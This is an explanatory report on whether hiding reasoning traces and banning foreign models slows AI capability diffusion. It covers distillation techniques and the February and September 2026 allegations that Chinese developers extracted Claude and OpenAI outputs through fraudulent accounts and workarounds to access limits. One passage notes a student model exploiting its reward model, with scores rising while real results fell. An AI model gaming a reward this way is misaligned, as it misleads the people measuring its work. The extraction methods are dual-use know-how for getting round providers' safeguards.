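# Do limits on reasoning traces and bans on foreign models slow the spread of AI capabilities?

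## What would it mean for a restriction to slow the spread of AI capabilities?

A large language model is a program that generates text, computer code and other output in reply to a request. What it can do depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets during training using large amounts of data and computing power. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, stays with its provider, and outsiders can only query it through the provider's service. An open-weight model is released with its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI (GLM).

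Software uses a closed model through an API, an interface that sends requests to the hosted model and returns its outputs. Many recent models write out their steps before giving a final answer, including approaches to the problem, checks and corrections. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. It is good training material for other models, which is one reason the leading closed providers now hide it.

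Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word originally referred to a 2015 technique in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but people now use it for almost any training on a stronger model's text. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, so the word doesn't imply wrongdoing. The dispute is about rivals who collect a closed model's outputs against its provider's terms.

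### Outputs going out, weights coming back

Capabilities move between countries along two routes here, and it helps to keep them apart.

One way capabilities spread is through model outputs. Developers abroad, especially in China, query closed American models and keep the answers as training data. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax gained access through resellers and fraudulent accounts. Account bans and limits on reasoning traces reduce what a foreign developer can collect or make each useful answer more expensive.

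The other flow is of model weights. Chinese developers publish models, and users everywhere download them, including American companies. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and Anysphere built a model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. A ban on foreign models forbids some group of users, perhaps federal agencies or every firm in a country, to run the downloaded models, but the developers keep the models and everything they learned in making them.

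The flow of outputs and the flow of weights can be connected. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text from Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot, Kimi's developer, trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, then some of Claude's capabilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi. A limit on outputs might therefore also reduce the capabilities that spread through weights a release or two later. But a rule against running Kimi in American agencies does not limit the flow of outputs, because it does not stop Moonshot from querying Claude.

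### Lag, cost and adoption

"Slowing the spread" can refer to quite different quantities, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind.

The most familiar is the capability lag: the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a follower's model that matches it on a stated measure. The stated measure matters, since a follower can draw level on mathematics tests and remain well behind on long programming jobs. The economist Li Gan, in a model of rivalry between a leading and a following country, adds a further distinction. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the lag in calendar months from catch-up time, meaning the number of months for which the leader could stop work entirely and still be ahead. In his scenario a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because the closer it gets, the less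 there is left to copy. (He takes those figures from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. They are assumptions.)

Spread can also be measured by the cost of reaching a given capability, which falls all the time, with or without distillation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the paper's account, better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance from that computation. More developers can then afford any fixed level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. But the same improvements raise the performance that the biggest spenders can achieve (the performance effect), so the cost of a given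 capability can fall sharply without any change in the lag between the leaders and everyone else.

Distillation doesn't fit neatly into that scheme, which is why it attracts so much attention. Distilling the strongest model helps only developers who are behind it, whereas a better algorithm helps everyone who learns of it.

Finally, adoption is the use of a capability by firms, people and governments, as distinct from its existence. It is hard to observe. In October 2026, Chinese models took the top three places by volume of text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) had already warned against reading much into such rankings, because most people who use Claude probably do not use OpenRouter.

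A restriction can raise a follower's costs without making it fall further behind or reducing adoption of its models. In a hypothetical case, an American company releases a model in January. A Chinese follower trains partly on that model's answers, spends $50 million and matches it in August. The American company then hides its reasoning traces. For the next round, the follower pays mathematicians and programmers to write worked solutions, and rents more computing time so that its model can practise on its own. This costs $80 million, 60 per cent more than before, but the extra work runs in parallel with the rest, so the new model is again seven months behind. Firms in Jakarta and Ohio download it as before.

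Suppose instead that the US government leaves reasoning traces unrestricted but bans American companies from using the Chinese model. Companies in Ohio lose access to it, but the lag is still seven months and the cost is still $50 million.

Whether either restriction worked depends on its purpose. The ban on foreign models partly addresses legislators' fear of depending on Chinese suppliers, but not their fear of what a rival's army might do with a strong model.

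### A late model or a slower developer

Suppose the lag does grow. It can grow once, or it can keep growing.

Suppose the same follower is seven months behind. If a restriction forces it to do three months of rework, after which it returns to its old speed, the lag grows to ten months and stays there. If the restriction instead halves the follower's speed relative to the leader's, the lag grows by six months every year, reaching thirteen months after the first year and nineteen after the second. Half a year in, the lag is ten months in both cases, so measuring it then would not show which effect the restriction had.

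Recent news offers a possible example of a delay and of a fall in speed. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed person attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. So far, this is a delay to one model. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That would look more like a fall in speed, although a yearly release can bring as much progress as two half-yearly ones if each step is bigger. It would also result from chip rules, not hidden reasoning. Reuters states without qualification that the safeguards have slowed Chinese development, but that claim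 is too strong for evidence from a handful of anonymous sources, one of whom attributed the GLM-5.5 delay only partly to safeguards.

Gan's model offers a way to think about which of the two to expect. His follower advances by its own research, at a speed *a*, and by diffusion from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is therefore *a* + *δG*. If the leader moves at a steady speed *ν*, faster than *a*, the gap settles where the two speeds are equal:

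*G\** = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that capability is measured in months of the leader's progress, so that *ν* = 1. The follower's own research runs at *a* = 0.3, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, so the gap settles at 0.7 / 0.1, or seven months. If a restriction halves diffusion to *δ* = 0.05, the follower's speed drops at once from 1 to 0.65 and it starts to fall behind. As the gap widens, there is more to copy, so the follower speeds up again and the gap settles at fourteen months. Half of that increase takes a little over a year. The follower stays slow only if diffusion stops altogether, in which case its speed remains 0.3 and it falls more than eight months further behind each year.

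On these assumptions, a restriction that blocks only some diffusion delays the follower, possibly for a long time, and only one that blocks all diffusion permanently lowers the follower's speed. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Diffusion may not rise in proportion to the gap. Gan's diffusion term also covers all knowledge that passes from leader to follower, whereas hiding reasoning traces affects only the part that passes through model outputs. In his calibration, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure is easy to misuse because it follows from the lag and catch-up time he assumed, rather than from measurement.

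### What would have happened anyway

A restriction slowed a follower if the follower would have progressed faster without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, and comparing the follower's progress before and after it is a poor substitute because many other things change at the same time. A follower that falls two months further behind after its access tightens might have done so anyway because the leader doubled its spending. A follower that keeps pace might have caught up if its access hadn't tightened. This problem was acute in November 2026, when a US rule restricting Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on the 19th and Z.ai missed its date the same month.

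The comparison also has to allow for substitutes. A developer that loses one source of training data will look for another, and the closest substitute is another teacher model. Reuters reported that Moonshot began to distil Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the account to a person familiar with the company, who also said that the safeguards had slowed its work. The safeguards could have slowed Moonshot even though it found substitutes, because a substitute can be good enough to use and still worse than the original.

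Human experts are another source of worked solutions, which American developers already buy from data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, writes in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that China has no comparable industry, and that one team there tried local vendors but gave up on them because of their quality. He expects such an industry to develop fairly quickly if distillation stops, since it needs little capital or technology. A follower can also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a problem and training rewards the good ones. Followers can work out a leader's methods from public information, too. Epoch AI points out that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

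A restriction on distillation slows a follower by the difference between the time distillation saves and the time the next best alternative would save. If distillation saves a developer a year and hiring experts would save it ten months, a perfect block delays the developer by two months.

Bans on foreign models can be analyzed the same way, by looking at users instead of developers. An American firm that must give up Qwen may switch to a closed American model, find another open-weight one, or drop the product. In the first case, the ban reduces adoption of Chinese models but not of the capability, and the firm pays more. How often that would happen depends on the alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want.

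### How much would followers lose?

One of two opposed views is that copying largely explains why the gap between Chinese and American models is narrow, so blocking it would widen the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Anthropic makes a slightly more cautious claim, that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

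The best argument for this view is based on computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Something must be making up for the missing chips, and distillation is a good candidate because it helps followers but not leaders. Without it, Chinese developers would need chips that American export rules are meant to deny them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* bases its case for sanctions on this reasoning but grants that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign adds.

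The opposing view is that followers would lose little. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that distilled text mostly gives a model its start. He says the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's text is of no use. DeepSeek showed in its work on R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, that developers can train such a model without borrowed traces. Xu expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek and mild for those inside large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have their own data.

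Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the model that others copy and Millidge's company does some copying. They also agree on more than their tone suggests. Millidge accepts that distillation is useful, and Anthropic does not claim that it accounts for everything. They disagree about how good the substitutes are and how soon a developer could have them running. Millidge concedes that starting without a teacher's traces works but is less efficient and uses more computing power. This matters more than he allows, because a developer with spare chips can easily supply the extra computing power, while Moonshot, which rents its training capacity abroad and may be about to lose it, is much less able to.

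## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

When a provider cuts off a trailing developer, how much the developer loses depends on what it was getting from the provider's model. A familiar use is collecting text for a student model to imitate. Developers also have stronger models grade the student's work or write exercises for it, and some training methods need numbers that a closed model's API does not return.

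### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked on image and speech recognition at Google and wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users. They observed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers contain a lot of information. It may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model trained only on the label "car" doesn't receive this information.

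For each possible label *i*, the classifier computes a score *zᵢ*. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

The sum runs over all labels *j*, and *T* is the temperature, normally 1. As a made-up example, suppose the BMW scores 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.0006 per cent, and a student that matches them learns little beyond "car". At *T* = 4 they are 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 per cent. The order is the same, but the smaller values are now large enough to influence training.

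The student trains at the same high temperature to bring its own probabilities *q* close to the teacher's probabilities *p*. If the developer knows the correct label, a further term rewards the student for predicting it at the normal temperature:

*L* = *w* · *T*² · *H*(*p*, *q*) + (1 − *w*) · *H*(*y*, *q*′)

*L* is the loss, the number that training reduces. *y* is the correct label, *q*′ is the student's probabilities at *T* = 1, and *w* sets the balance between the two terms. *H* is the cross-entropy, *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, which for a given *p* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher's probabilities. The first term is multiplied by *T*² because high temperatures reduce its effect on the student by roughly that factor. One factor of *T* comes from dividing the scores by *T*, and the other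 from the flattened probabilities being closer together.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained in the normal way made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities that the large network assigned to each digit. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits. After they corrected a single parameter that made the smaller network guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

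A language model is also a classifier. Its labels are tokens (words or pieces of words), which it picks one at a time. A developer with the teacher's parameters can compute the probability of every token at every position, while a customer of a closed model mostly gets the text. According to Interconnects, API models don't expose the information needed to match these probabilities, so this original form of distillation isn't possible with them.

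### Training on text the teacher wrote

Supervised fine-tuning needs only text. The developer sends the teacher a question *x*, receives a reply consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, and trains the student to predict each token of the reply from the question and the tokens before it:

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ₋₁*)

The sum runs over the positions *t* from 1 to *n*, and *q*(…) is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum, because the student only has to write the reply.

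Training on the teacher's text uses the correct-label term of the 2015 loss, with the teacher's token in place of the correct label. The student gets one token per position instead of a full list of probabilities, but the difference shrinks over many replies. If the teacher continues a sentence with "so" 70 per cent of the time and "but" 30 per cent, the average loss at that point over many replies is −0.7 log *q*(so) − 0.3 log *q*(but), where *q* is the student's probability for each word. This is the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. A customer who buys text is therefore training the student to match the same probabilities as an owner who can read them directly, but needs more data.

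*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes such a data set. DeepSeek sampled several replies to each reasoning question from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This produced about 600,000 reasoning records. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 records on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The full set averages 5,355 tokens per record, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek estimated that the computing time cost $10,000 for creating its fine-tuning data and $284,000 for training R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, on top of an existing base model.

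Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post on his natolambert Substack, that finding good questions is now often harder than collecting replies, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty updating their recipes to use stronger teachers. Lambert also notes in Interconnects that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. If he is right, a provider that guards only its newest model may leave an equally useful teacher available.

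A student model can also learn from a closed model without querying it, by training on outputs that customers have already published. Rules about API access cannot prevent this. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in the pretraining of V3-Base, the model underneath R1, but that it found many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly.

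### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text works less well the longer the student's reply is. In training, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. After its first mistake, it is in a situation that the teacher's replies rarely cover.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the reply and the teacher score every token of it. In its usual form, the loss for one reply is

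*L* = Σₜ [log *q*(*yₜ* | …) − log *p*(*yₜ* | …)]

and the developer averages it over many replies by the student. The dots stand for the question and the preceding tokens, and *p* is now the teacher's probability for the token that the student chose. Suppose the student wrote "therefore" with a probability of 0.6 at a point where the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.01. The token adds log 0.6 − log 0.01 = 4.1 to the loss, and training makes the student less likely to write it there. A token to which both models give similar probabilities adds almost nothing. The student thus gets its correction at the exact point where it departed from the teacher.

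Exact on-policy distillation requires a teacher that returns probabilities for text it did not write. According to Lambert, closed APIs do not expose these probabilities. The developer therefore needs a teacher whose parameters it holds, such as its own larger model or an open-weight one. A closed model can offer only a rough substitute, by commenting on the student's attempt or rewriting it. Lambert sees developers increasingly relying on a version of the method with several teachers.

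### Grading answers and writing tasks

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it needs only one grade for each. In DeepSeek's method, called group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those in attempts with a negative *A* less likely, within limits on how far one update can go. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0, *A* is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

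In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code, so no teacher model is needed to grade the work. DeepSeek did use an older model, V2.5, to write programs that generate test cases for 7,655 competition problems. Writing and advice have to be judged, so DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of replies, four times per pair and with the replies in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate reward model on them.

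DeepSeek's paper describes using its own models to write exercises and grade answers. A closed model could do the same through any API that answers questions, because exercises and grades are text. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria.

The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning. Lambert replied that graders are messy and that no developer could afford to use the strongest models as graders. DeepSeek's figures support his point about cost. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million in total. Even if each of the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek had graded one attempt, they would have covered fewer than 300 of those steps.

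A developer can get around this by having the closed model grade a sample and training a cheaper reward model on the grades. DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs took at least 264,000 judgments, so 150,000 exchanges could supply a good part of such a set. The student may then learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. DeepSeek observed this with its own reward model, whose scores kept rising while the student's results on programming contests fell, and it used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

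### What a trace adds to an answer

For fine-tuning, the reasoning trace is the most valuable text that a provider can hide. A small invented example shows why. Take this question:

> Pens come in packs of 4 and packs of 7. What is the largest number of pens that nobody can buy exactly?

The developer sends it to the teacher, which writes a trace and then a reply, "The answer is 17." The trace might read:

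> Packs of 4 make 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. One pack of 7 allows 7, 11, 15 and 19. Two allow 14 and 18, and three allow 21. So 13 is impossible. Wait, 17 is impossible too. 18, 19, 20 and 21 all work, and adding packs of 4 reaches every larger number. So 17 is the largest.

The developer checks the answer, 17, against the known solution and joins the question, trace and answer into one record, with markers at the start and end of the reasoning. A provider that hides the trace might show a summary instead, such as "Packs of 4 and 7 make every number from 18 to 21 but not 17." In the table, each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, and the markers are not counted. Real models split text a little differently.

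| Record | Tokens the student learns to predict | Total with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5 | 29 |
| Summary and answer | 21 | 45 |
| Trace and answer | 81 | 105 |

In the answer-only record, four of the five tokens would be the same for any question with a numerical answer. Only "17" is specific to the pen question, and the student has to predict it directly from the question, without intermediate steps. In the trace, most numbers follow from the few before them, so each prediction is easier to learn, and the same steps would work for packs of 5 and 9. The trace also contains a premature guess and its correction. The summary keeps the decisive fact but omits the search that led to it.

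Real traces are much longer. The mathematics records in DeepSeek's set average 6,094 tokens. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 per cent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that replies without a separate reasoning stage, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. The two models differ in many other ways, but the amount of text alone does not explain the gap. Taking the most common answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 and barely raised GPT-4o's score.

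*DeepSeek-R1* adds that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn. Lambert thinks that data without reasoning tokens "would be very hard to train on". Both are practitioners' judgments, not findings from a controlled comparison of records with and without traces. R1-Zero had no traces to imitate and received rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, yet its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A trace saves the student the search, which took R1-Zero those 5.3 million attempts.

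### How far a thousand traces go

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated how few traces a student model needs. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics and science competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which still returned its traces at the time, work through each one. They removed faulty records and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 records, covering 50 subject areas and favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 records took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

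The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 to 15 of 30 problems. Gemini scored 60.0 per cent. The student's score also rose from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, and from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The paper's headline AIME score for the student, 56.7 per cent, includes the effect of a technique unrelated to distillation. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

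The choice of traces mattered a good deal. With 1,000 records picked at random, the student scored only 36.7 per cent on the AIME. With all 59,000 it scored 53.3 per cent, but training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and the difference from its score with the selected thousand is well within chance on a 30-problem test. Muennighoff and colleagues made 59,000 requests to get their 1,000 records, but most of their filters used only the questions, so they could have filtered first and sent Gemini far fewer requests. A limit on the number of queries might therefore hinder this kind of training less than it seems to.

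The correctness of the traces mattered less than one would expect. Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer by the team's own grading, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. To explain the whole result, they hypothesise that pretraining had already exposed Qwen to large amounts of reasoning, which the traces merely activated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same model again, treats this hypothesis as a finding of the experiment. But a few examples could also produce a large gain by teaching a simple, widely useful habit, such as checking one's work.

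Under either explanation, a capable base model needs few traces to start reasoning, so a provider that lets through one in a hundred may still let through enough. The traces can also come from an open-weight model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that s1.1, the later version of the student, used traces from the open-weight R1 instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it the better model. According to Interconnects, Google has since hidden Gemini's traces, probably for fear of distillation. Anyone can still repeat the experiment with R1.

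### Students of different sizes

DeepSeek used far more data, fine-tuning several open-weight models on its 800,000 records with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table compares the Qwen students' scores, in per cent, with those of their teacher and two other models, GPT-4o and a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

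| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
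| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest Qwen student scores close to its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token. Smaller students score lower, though the drop is uneven. The smallest still beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but on GPQA it is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The students also differ in their starting models, as the two smallest began as Qwen versions specialised in mathematics and the two larger ones as general versions. The starting model matters apart from its size. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 on the AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with less than half as many parameters.

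DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, with 512 attempts per step. The resulting model still scored 25.6 points below the distilled version on the AIME and 17 points below it on LiveCodeBench. For a model of this size, distillation therefore gave better results with less compute.

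That does not mean distillation can replace reinforcement learning in general. The traces came from a much larger model that had gained its skill through reinforcement learning, and the comparison leaves out the cost of that training. It also tests only DeepSeek's early 2025 methods on one base model. DeepSeek expects that further advances will require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and it says that adding reinforcement learning to the distilled students could have improved them substantially.

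### What does not carry over well

Broad knowledge is hard to pass on this way, because a student model can learn only the facts that appear in the records. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens are about 0.03 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. The student's other knowledge has to come from its own pretraining. This fits the sharp drop on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Epoch AI has noticed the same pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall.

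A small student also has limited capacity. Hinton and colleagues saw this in 2015, when they cut their student network to 30 units per layer and found that it did best at moderate temperatures, where it could largely ignore the teacher's least likely labels. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of capabilities. Capacity is less of a limit for rival developers such as DeepSeek, whose base model of 671 billion parameters is large enough to learn what a teacher's text can offer.

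The limit that matters most for rivals is how much a model can learn from another's outputs when the other model acquired its behaviour by trial and error. R1's training gives a rough measure. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6 per cent on the AIME, and R1-Zero, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning, reached 77.9. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of rewritten traces from R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 59.0, which was about 70 per cent of R1-Zero's gain, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0.

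Practice probably matters even more for software agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A trace from Claude can show how Claude recovered when a test failed, but the student model will cause different failures and needs to practise on those. R1 scored 49.2 per cent on a standard test of real software repairs, only moderately better than V3's 42.0. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking the work takes so long.

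Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher model's text as "the start of a long, strenuous process". He thinks this fine-tuning helps most when a developer is starting from nothing in a field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. In the reinforcement learning that follows, most of the computing goes into generating the student model's own attempts.

### What each restriction removes

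Hiding reasoning traces removes the best material for fine-tuning, but any customer can still ask the model for answers, grades and tasks. A provider can withhold those from a developer only by keeping it off the service. If a ban on foreign models covered private companies, an American developer that uses Kimi as a teacher would lose everything in the table, including token probabilities, which no closed model offers.

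| What the developer obtains | What it is good for | Does a closed API supply it? | Restriction that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Fine-tuning on short replies, checking other data | Yes | Blocking access |
| Summaries of the reasoning | Fine-tuning on condensed solutions | Where the provider shows them | Dropping the summaries, or blocking access |
| Reasoning traces | Fine-tuning that starts a model reasoning | Mostly not by design, though Lambert says developers get them out | Hiding or altering the traces, if it holds, or blocking access |
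| Token probabilities | Probability matching, on-policy distillation | Not in the form these methods need, according to Lambert | Withholding them, as closed APIs already do |
| Grades | Rewards for reinforcement learning, training a reward model | Yes, as ordinary text | Blocking access |
| Tasks and test cases | Exercises for reinforcement learning | Yes, as ordinary text | Blocking access |

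## What is known about distillation from closed American models?

Chinese researchers have published papers that name a closed American model as the teacher, so the existence of the practice is not seriously disputed. American companies and agencies also attribute far larger campaigns to China's leading developers, and those claims are disputed. The main evidence for them is the companies' own records of who queried their models, which outsiders cannot check. US agencies have added accusations based on unpublished information, and some of their most specific claims have dates that do not fit.

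### The accusations of February 2026

The suspicion goes back to at least 2024. That year, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's API.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quotes the memo and gives its title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Citing an internal review, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report reposted as *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, went further and said that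 Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The account activity is evidence of an attempt to gain access, but it doesn't show what went into any DeepSeek model.

Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the main subject of OpenAI's memo, accounted for less than 1 per cent of those exchanges. Google reported a case that month involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

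### What a provider can see

Anthropic gives fairly specific grounds for naming each company. It says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and that it traced them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, it matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also relied on network addresses and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services.

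Anthropic has published a few example prompts but not the logs, so readers cannot verify its attributions. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports chip export controls and, in the same post, presents distillation as a reason to keep them.

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that somebody at a company used Claude, but weaker evidence of what happened to the answers, because the training takes place on the developer's own machines. Anthropic mostly infers the purpose from the requests. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill make little sense except as a way to produce training data. The same is true of DeepSeek's requests that Claude write out the reasoning behind an already finished answer. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those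 subjects.

Occasionally the logs provide much better evidence than a pattern in the traffic. Anthropic says in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could watch part of the student model's training through the conversations themselves, but it describes this in only one sentence.

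### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

The September report covers seven Chinese developers, including the three from February. Anthropic gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
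| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | – |
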